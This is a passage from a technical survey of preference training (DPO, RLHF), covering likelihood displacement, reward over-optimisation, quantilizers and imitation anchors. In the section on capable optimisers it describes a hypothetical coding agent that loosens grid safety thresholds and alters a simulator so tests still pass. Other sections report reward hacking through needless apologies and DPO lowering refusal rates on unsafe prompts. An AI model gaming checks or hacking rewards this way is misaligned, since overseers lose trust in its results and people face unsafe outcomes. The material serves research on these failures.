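In that restricted penalty, each response contributes an amount proportional to $t\log t$, where $t$ is its new probability divided by its reference probability. This amount is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, instead of at 1. Responses can't all shrink to 37% of their reference probability if the penalty covers every response, since the total must stay at one, but both can if it covers only two. Pipano and colleagues prove that whenever some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, every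 solution to the second objective cuts the labelled responses to 37% of their reference probability or less.

Raising $\beta$ doesn't help either. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a dataset in which no response appears twice and a policy flexible enough to set each probability separately. A policy is then optimal if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response any positive probability, however tiny. $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but not which policies are optimal.

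A real model can't set each probability separately, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. The result describes which policies the loss permits, and which of them training produces depends on the starting point, the network and the optimiser. The policy produced can be a bad one. Fisch and colleagues analyse a toy model that ignores word order, and find that DPO moves probability towards texts that repeat whichever token most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. For example, if the main difference is that the chosen response has two more instances of "please" than the rejected one, DPO favours the text "please please please".

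### From a cautious learner to an SFT term

Adding an imitation term looks like a patch, but Liu and colleagues derive it from a principle. The comparisons fit many reward models, which disagree about responses outside the data. A cautious learner prepares for the worst of them. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the reward model that makes it look worst, but pays a price for contradicting the comparisons:

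$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when the reward model's scores contradict the judges' choices. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the policy's score is measured relative to that of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The number $\eta$ sets how much the adversary gains from a low score relative to the penalty for a poor fit.

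In the three-response example, let the baseline be "always $a$". If a policy gives $c$ half the time, the adversary can assign $c$ a terrible reward without raising the preference loss, since no comparison includes $c$. A policy that always gives $a$ matches the baseline, so the two expectations cancel whatever the rewards are, and the adversary can't lower the difference between them.

Three steps turn this contest into an ordinary loss.

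1. Under certain conditions on the set of reward models, the order of play doesn't matter, so the adversary can move first and the policy second.
2. Once the reward is fixed, the best policy $\pi_r$ is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in RLHF. Substituting it leaves a problem in the reward alone: minimise $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[-r(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)$.
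3. The DPO substitution, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, replaces the reward with its policy. The $Z$ terms cancel, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ becomes the DPO loss, and the reference probabilities in the first term are constants that drop out.

What remains is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

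The second term is SFT on responses from the baseline policy, with weight $\lambda=\eta\beta$. Under these conditions, maximising against an adversarial reward is equivalent to adding an imitation term.

The theorem also limits how far the learned policy can fall short of any target policy $\pi$. With $N$ comparisons and rewards between 0 and $R$, the shortfall in average reward is, with high probability, at most

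$$\frac{k\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt N}$$

where $k$ depends on how rich the set of reward models is. The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ compares how wrong a reward model can be about the target policy's responses with how wrong it is on the dataset. If the dataset contains plenty of responses like the target's, $C_\pi$ is small. If no comparison bears on them, a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about the target, so $C_\pi$ can be infinite and the bound empty.

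The data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, not the bad responses, so the guarantee for "always $a$" holds even if no comparison involves $c$. The theorem gives no guarantee about an excellent response that was never compared with anything, such as answer D in the previous section.

The bound is too loose to be useful as a number, since with $R=5$ the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ alone exceeds 22,000. The proof also assumes perfect optimisation, and its condition on the order of play holds for linear reward models but not generally for neural networks. The theorem does help explain why the combined loss should work, and Liu and colleagues measured gains over plain DPO on chat models. The theorem also suggests using less imitation relative to preference as the data grows. Its $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the relative weight on imitation should halve when the number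 of comparisons quadruples.

The gradient shows what the extra term does that the KL weight can't. When the baseline is the chosen response, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\Big[(s+\eta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big],\qquad s=\sigma\big(\beta(h_l-h_w)\big)$$

With $\eta=0$ this is plain DPO, and the upward push on the chosen response has the same weight as the downward push on the rejected one. The KL weight $\beta$ and the reference model enter only through the common factor $\beta s$, so for a single pair they change the length of the step but not its direction. Over a dataset they can also change the direction, because they affect how much each pair counts relative to the others. A positive $\eta$ gives the upward push more weight, which changes the direction even for a single pair. This extra push remains after the model has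 learned the pair, when $s$ and the DPO term approach zero.

### The imitated text need not be human

The theorem requires only that the comparison data cover the baseline responses, so a person doesn't have to have written them. Liu and colleagues used the chosen responses, which in many datasets come from models, and note that the initial model's responses are another option.

Fisch and colleagues reach that other option from a similar starting point. They seek the policy that does best under the least favourable of several plausible reward models, which leads them to add $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the DPO loss. RLHF puts the two policies in the opposite order. Minimising the divergence in the order used here amounts to SFT on the model's own earlier output.

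In the three-response example, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(b)$ to $\pi(a)$, so this imitation term alone determines the pair's total probability, which it keeps at 90%. Preference training moves probability from $b$ to $a$, and $c$ stays at exactly 10%. Imitating $a$ instead drives $c$ to zero, which assumes that responses outside the data are worse than the chosen one. Imitating either kind of text determines the total that DPO leaves open, but who wrote the text still matters because it affects the text's quality.

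### Likelihood displacement

In theory, the chosen response can lose probability, and in practice it often does. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

Researchers had previously attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues tested a setting without any of these factors. They gave small open models a statement to agree or disagree with in a single token, ran SFT on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on one prompt with one preference pair. The preferred token's probability still fell by 21 to 96 percentage points at its lowest, averaged over ten runs for each pair.

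| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "no"; Yes |

The first row is the largest fall and does no harm, since the model still agrees. The last is smaller and reverses the answer.

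The cause is how a model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and each token has a vector of its own. A token's score is the inner product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two tokens share, which here is the meaning "no".

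In a toy example with two dimensions, agreement and emphasis, No is $(-2,0)$, Never is $(-3,1)$ and Yes is $(2,0)$. Subtracting Never from No gives $(1,-1)$. A step in that direction changes the score of No by $-2$, of Never by $-4$ and of Yes by $+2$. The score of No rises relative to Never, as the loss requires, but the score of Yes rises relative to both, and after enough steps Yes has the highest score.

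"No" loses score in the toy example because its inner product with "Never", 6, is larger than its inner product with itself, 4. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of the same form. They add up the hidden embeddings along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high value means that the model represents the two responses in similar ways. Because the derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable and sets some varying coefficients to one, they tested the measure by sorting the pairs in a standard dataset by it and training on groups of 512. The higher a group's value, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the groups with the lowest values it rose. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits separating the two texts, had almost no power to predict these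 changes.

Pairs of similar responses are common in *on-policy* data, where the model writes both responses itself. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. The models were already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After training, the models refused less often, even though the data included no helpfulness examples that would have encouraged compliance. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

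Adding an SFT term on the chosen refusals prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more. Filters that kept up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Filtering removes the pairs that cause harmful updates, while the SFT term counteracts those updates during training. The experiment used two small models and a task with an unusually large share of near-identical pairs, so it doesn't show that filtering is better in general. It does show that an SFT term can be less effective than filtering when the problem is in the comparisons themselves.

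### Where the lost probability goes

It is hard to predict which responses will gain probability. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, argue that much of the lost probability goes to the response that was already most likely. In a test limited to one question, $11\times12$, they trained a model with half a billion parameters to prefer five correct responses over five incorrect ones, leaving its most likely response out of both sets. The correct responses became more likely and the incorrect ones less, as intended, but the omitted response also became more likely. DPO can reinforce a wrong answer if it is the model's most likely one and is missing from the data.

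*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that updates from one pair also affect responses with related meanings in other pairs. This may lower a chosen response's probability even when training on its own pair would not.

Most of these accounts are based on a single update. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) followed whole training runs and measured separately whether the upward and downward pushes moved the model towards the responses it gave at the end of training. On prompts like those in training, the upward push accounted for most of this movement. On related but unfamiliar prompts, the downward push at first moved the model away from its final responses and later towards them. Wang and colleagues warn against explaining a full run from a single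 step, and suggest that the downward push may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT.

### When the chosen response ought to fall

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a follow-up to the original DPO paper, argue that a fall is what one should expect. Their argument rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

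The right-hand side is negative whenever the two policies differ, so if training changes the policy at all, responses typical of the reference model lose log-probability on average. Developers often make the reference model by running SFT on the chosen responses, which makes those responses typical of it.

Suppose half the chosen answers to a prompt are formal and half casual, and the reference model has learned to produce each style half the time. If training shifts the model to 80% formal, the log-probability rises by 0.47 for formal answers and falls by 0.92 for casual ones. The average log-probability of the chosen answers then falls by 0.22, but this doesn't indicate a fault in training. In a summarisation experiment, the average for chosen responses also fell when SFT preceded DPO, but it stayed above its starting level without SFT.

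The identity is correct, but it concerns an average over the reference model's own outputs and doesn't explain everything Razin and colleagues saw. In their single-token tests, the right answer was always the same token, and the reference model gave it less than full probability, so training could have raised that probability. Displacement also occurred in base models that had no SFT. The identity also doesn't show which responses gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues caution that DPO lowers the probability of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses, which could cause over-fitting.

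A fall in the chosen response's probability, known as likelihood displacement, is weak evidence of harm by itself. A request for a summary has many good answers, so any one wording can become rarer while the summaries improve. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. On an unsafe prompt, however, probability can shift from refusals to compliant responses. Sampling from the trained model distinguishes the two cases, whereas the chosen response's probability falls in both.

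This matters for the choice of remedy because some remedies don't allow the chosen response's probability to fall. Asadi and colleagues add a constraint that this probability must rise and the rejected response's must fall. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that is lowest when a probability stays where it was, and report less displacement with results comparable to DPO's. Guo and colleagues object to added supervised terms because these terms may work against the aim of preference training. Their method uses no imitation. It splits the DPO loss into a part that uses the labels and a regulariser that doesn't, and computes the regulariser over all responses by treating everything outside the data as one large response. The probabilities of unseen responses then stay in the same proportion to each other, while the chosen response gains relative to them and the rejected one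 loses.

Filtering also has a drawback, since it can discard most of the comparisons. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats displacement as a critical flaw of direct methods, but argues that near-identical pairs may hold useful local information even when they are unsuitable for a loss that widens the gap between them.

The case for the imitation term also assumes that the unseen response is bad, as it is in the three-response example. The single comparison would look the same if $c$ had a true reward of 3, but the careless DPO solution would then get an average reward of 2, while imitating $a$ would get only 1. Pessimism about unseen responses is usually right, but it gives up a lot of reward when one of them, like answer D, is better than anything in the data.

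## Theory: what staying close to demonstrated behaviour protects against

Keeping a model close to demonstrated behaviour makes it less likely to give answers better than any in its data, but it limits the damage from errors in the learned reward. How much protection this gives depends on how training measures closeness and on whose behaviour the model stays close to.

### How far a learned reward can be trusted

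A reward model approximates the judges' preferences, and training another model to score well on it amplifies its errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurement of over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its "gold" scores to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

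As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns at about 7.4 times. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct methods such as DPO.

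A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop sooner, as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty protects only by limiting how far the policy moves.

Random noise in the proxy can't always explain the fall. If the noise is independent of true quality and both follow a normal distribution with equal variance, half of every extra proxy point reflects higher true quality, so true quality keeps rising. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as a systematic bias or rare but enormous mistakes. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites a finding by Kwa and colleagues that KL penalties can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution.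 Suppose one response in a million has a score that is 1,000 points too high. A policy can produce such responses 1% of the time at a KL divergence of only 0.08, which raises its average score by 10 points without improving its true quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the safe distance depends on the amount of comparison data. The experiments used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters, proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-8,192 sampling. The paper's theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the comparisons should raise it by about 0.7 nats, the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are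 natural. If gains are proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises them by only 40%.

The experiments rule out gains proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in the main test. The study reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model instead of training a new policy, so it may miss some of what happens in reinforcement learning.

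### When the optimizer is very capable

In these experiments, over-optimization produced worse text, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses agents capable enough to do serious harm. It considers fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes, such as one that rewards a coding agent managing an energy grid for fewer power cuts and more passed simulation tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which an incompetent agent could not do.

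They prove that a safe reward must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V_{\text{safe}})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(V_{\text{arb}})\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the proxy, and $I$ is the information they share. $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest acceptable value, $V_{\text{arb}}$ is roughly the value that results from optimising an arbitrary goal, and $\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried is $p$. If $V_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5, $V_{\text{arb}}$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum $I$ is about 2.3 billion bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so this would take more than two billion comparisons.

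The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or that outcomes fall into known groups whose members have equal value, with no relation between groups. Real reward models generalise much more flexibly, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much data developers need. The result is better read as a reason not to rely on fixing errors one at a time. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an imperfect reward can be useful if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to a harmless policy. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, doesn't show how close the agent must stay.

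### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has an explicit limit on harm. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes it as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising a reward. The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

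Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$ and reduces the others to zero. If $Q$ is the resulting policy, then for any cost $c$ that is never negative:

$$Q(y) \leq \frac{\gamma(y)}{q} \;\text{ for every } y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[c(y)] \leq \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\gamma}[c(y)]$$

If a harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the trusted policy, its probability at $q = 0.01$ is at most 1 in 100. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action ranks in the top 1%, as would happen if an error in the reward favoured the harm. The limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or has included it in the reward.

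Lowering $q$ gives diminishing returns. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.7 standard deviations but multiplies the limit on harm by ten. Quantilizing also limits how often excellent answers appear. If the trusted policy writes a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ writes it at most once in 10,000.

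*Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A quantilizer is easy to approximate with a language model, though, by sampling 1,000 responses, scoring them and choosing one of the top ten at random. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee. It can only pick a harmful response if one is among the $n$ samples, so it multiplies the probability of harm by at most $n$.

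Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, a problem that is harder to avoid. If an agent quantilizes three steps separately at $q = 0.01$, a harm that requires all three can become a million times more likely. To prevent this, the agent would need to quantilize whole plans instead of single steps. For a language model, that means quantilizing whole responses instead of single tokens.

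Ryan Carey sets out when the guarantee is worth having in *when to use quantilization* (2019). A quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee if the reward may omit unlimited harms but omits no large benefits. If the possible harm from any action has a known limit, maximising the reward can have a better guarantee. If demonstrated behaviour has large benefits that the reward omits, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because selecting for reward may remove those benefits. For example, if programmers usually back up files before editing them, a reward for speed would favour the rare demonstrations in which they didn't.

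### Why a KL budget is a weaker limit

A quantilizer limits how much more likely *any* response can become. KL divergence averages over the policy's responses and grows only with the logarithm of each increase. Suppose the trusted policy produces a harmful response 1 time in 10,000. A policy that produces only those harmful responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the trusted policy of $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2 nats.

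Other penalties fall between the two. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method from Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises the $\chi^2$ divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\gamma}\big[(\pi(y)/\gamma(y))^2\big]-1$, applied to an agent's states and actions. Because it squares the probability ratio, it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. The table limits each measure to its value for a quantilizer at $q = 0.01$, then shows the highest probability that the 1-in-10,000 harm could reach under any policy within that limit.

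| What training limits | Limit | Highest possible probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in any response's probability | 100 times | 1% |
| $\chi^2$ divergence | 99 | 10% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 57% |

These are worst cases, which arise only if the reward favours the harm. The penalty in RLHF can also protect better than the last row suggests. The ideal RLHF policy reweights the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so if all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no response can become more than $\exp(R/\beta)$ times as likely as under the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.22$, this factor is about 94, close to the quantilizer's. With $\beta = 0.05$, it is nearly 500 million, which gives no protection in practice.

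This is a reason to bound rewards as well as penalise drift. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* describes a method that keeps the reward between 0 and 1 by using the predicted probability that a response beats a reference response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for combining such bounds with a limit on drift. The formula supports this, since the protection depends on the ratio of $R$ to $\beta$.

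### The case for and against mimicry

Pure imitation is a quantilizer with $q = 1$. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, who led the early work on learning from comparisons, explains the appeal of imitation before criticising it. A perfect copy of a person would never do anything the person wouldn't do, so it wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless that person would. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including the argument that a model might imitate people during training while hiding a goal of its own.

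Christiano's main objection is that a learner may be unable to copy the demonstrator exactly, and the closest copy it can manage can be a bad one. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks slowly, so the KL divergence of slow success from the person's behaviour is infinite, while that of constant failure is 3 nats. By this measure, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, although anyone would prefer that it stack the blocks slowly.

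A language model can face the same problem when a demonstrator uses abilities or tools that the model lacks. If experts look up every reference they cite, a model without a search tool can learn to write references but not to check them. Quantilizing doesn't solve this, because the demonstrator never shows the behaviour that would suit the model.

One reply is to change the demonstrations. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* proposes that demonstrators adapt to what the learner can copy, and notes that researchers already do something similar by focusing on suitable tasks. The person could stack the blocks slowly, and the experts could write answers that admit when they haven't checked a reference. Christiano's fallback is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot's actions achieve what the demonstrator intended. Even though no demonstration shows the blocks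 being stacked slowly, a rater would prefer that to failure. But this brings back a learned score, with the errors that staying close to demonstrated behaviour is meant to limit. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* looks for a way to combine imitation with approval from the user, for systems that are stronger than people in some ways and weaker in others.

### When the anchor is a learned imitator

The reference model in RLHF only approximates the demonstrators, so staying close to it doesn't guarantee staying close to them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people never take a certain action, but an imitator takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of people from the imitator, which SFT minimises, is only 0.01. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people.

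Their main theorem concerns situations that the training data doesn't cover. It treats the imitator as an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each explanation, another makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. The training data fits both equally well, so if the second program is 100 bits longer, its weight remains $2^{-100}$ times that of the first. A policy that follows the second explanation after the event therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 69 nats, however long it continues. Over 1,000 tokens, that averages only 0.07 nats per token.

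More demonstrations help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Quantilizers have the same weakness. If people would cause a harm one time in 10,000, but an uncertain imitator gives it a probability of 1%, quantilizing the imitator at $q = 0.01$ provides no protection.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. They trained a policy to play a teacher, with Mixtral playing the student, and gave it more reward the more positive the student's replies were. When the policy was allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference model, also Mixtral, over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy moved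 partway towards this behaviour. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

Ten nats is enough to make certain an event that had a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. The theorem requires policies with nearly maximal reward to be generally simple, which the test doesn't show. Mixtral was also a plain pre-trained model, and its training data included all kinds of broken transcripts. SFT on demonstrations of careful teaching would probably have made silence less likely, at least in conversations similar to those demonstrations.

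They propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the demonstrators. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrators. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, show that such an imitator needs help less and less often, and that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator does.

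Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models, but they are reluctant to rely on this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, because the same explanation might be missing from all the models.

### Flawed and model-written demonstrations

These guarantees hold even if the demonstrators are not good at the task, as long as they are very unlikely to cause the harm in question. Demonstrations from a mediocre programmer who would never delete a customer's database can still help protect against deleting databases. But the guarantees only protect against rare harms. If 5% of demonstrations contain some error, a quantilizer at $q = 0.01$ could make that error every time. Carey replies that people may forget to penalise some failures in a reward, but should at least include the mistakes they often make themselves.

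Comparisons are well suited to correcting common mistakes, because judges will see plenty of them. In the RLHF formula with $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point penalty cuts an error rate of 5% to 0.7%. If the judges share the misconception behind the error, neither demonstrations nor comparisons remove it. The online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that people who are safe in ordinary situations may not be safe in extreme ones. Even a perfect imitator could therefore behave badly in extreme situations.

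When another model, the teacher, writes the demonstrations, the mathematics stays the same, but the trusted distribution is now the teacher's behaviour. Developers can no longer rely directly on the argument that people wouldn't do something, and have to measure how often the teacher would. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 responses, they would need about 30,000 of the teacher's responses with no cases of it, drawn from the situations in which the new model will work. If the teacher learned to exploit a reward model, for example by apologising needlessly, its demonstrations often contain that behaviour, and the anchor helps to preserve it.

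Limits also multiply when each model is anchored to the one before it. Suppose people cause a harm once in 10,000 times, and a model can make any response at most 100 times as likely as people do. That model may cause the harm once in 100 times, and a second model with the same limit, anchored to the first, may cause it every time. Anchoring every model to the original human demonstrations avoids this, but it also means that no model can give the best answers more than 100 times as often as people did.

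## Experiments that add an imitation term to preference training

DPO does not determine how much total probability the two compared responses keep, a gap that adding an SFT term on the chosen response resolves in theory. Researchers test whether the term also produces a better model by training the same model on the same comparisons with and without it. The gains have been large in some tests on mathematics and small or absent on chat.

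### Imitating the model's own correct solutions

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, worked with Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and an automatic check compared each final answer with the correct one. The researchers then formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. This gave them between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs. The loss for one pair was

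$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution. The left-hand term is ordinary DPO, and the right-hand term is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) averaged over tokens. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and, after trying values from 0.25 to 2, set $\alpha$ to 1.

They repeated the test on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after one round of training.

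| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5 | – | – |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with NLL | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, adding the NLL term to DPO raised accuracy by 11.3 points. On all three tests, the gain from the combined loss was about equal to the sum of the separate gains from SFT and DPO: 17.5 points versus 15.8 on GSM8K, 7.0 versus 7.0 on ARC, and 5.2 versus 4.2 on MATH.

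Running the two in sequence did not have this effect. On GSM8K, SFT on the chosen solutions raised the model's accuracy to 65.2%, and DPO then brought it back down to 60.3%. DPO with the NLL term, starting from the same SFT model, raised it to 73.1%. The model had already trained on those solutions, so the term must have helped at least partly by keeping DPO from undoing what SFT had taught. DPO also undid the gain from SFT on MATH. It didn't on ARC, where the combined loss beat SFT followed by DPO by only 1.3 points, about the sampling error for a test of 1,172 questions.

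The probabilities of the training solutions fit this account. Under plain DPO on GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely. Under SFT alone, they became more likely, but the rejected solutions did too, by almost as much, since right and wrong solutions to the same problem share much of their text. Only the combined loss made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

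The model wrote most of the text it was trained to imitate. In the ARC test it wrote all of it, because that dataset contains no worked solutions. For GSM8K, the researchers added the human-written solution to each problem's set of correct solutions so that the set would never be empty. The human solution was therefore one of many correct solutions for a problem the model usually solved, but it was the chosen response in every pair for a problem the model never solved.

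This kind of anchor improves as the model does. After each round, the newly trained model wrote new solutions and became the reference model for the next round. Accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% after the first round, then 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so most of the second round's gain came from the new solutions or the updated model rather than extra data. However, Pang and colleagues ran plain DPO only on the first round's pairs, so it is unknown how much the NLL term contributed to the later rounds.

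### The same term on chat data

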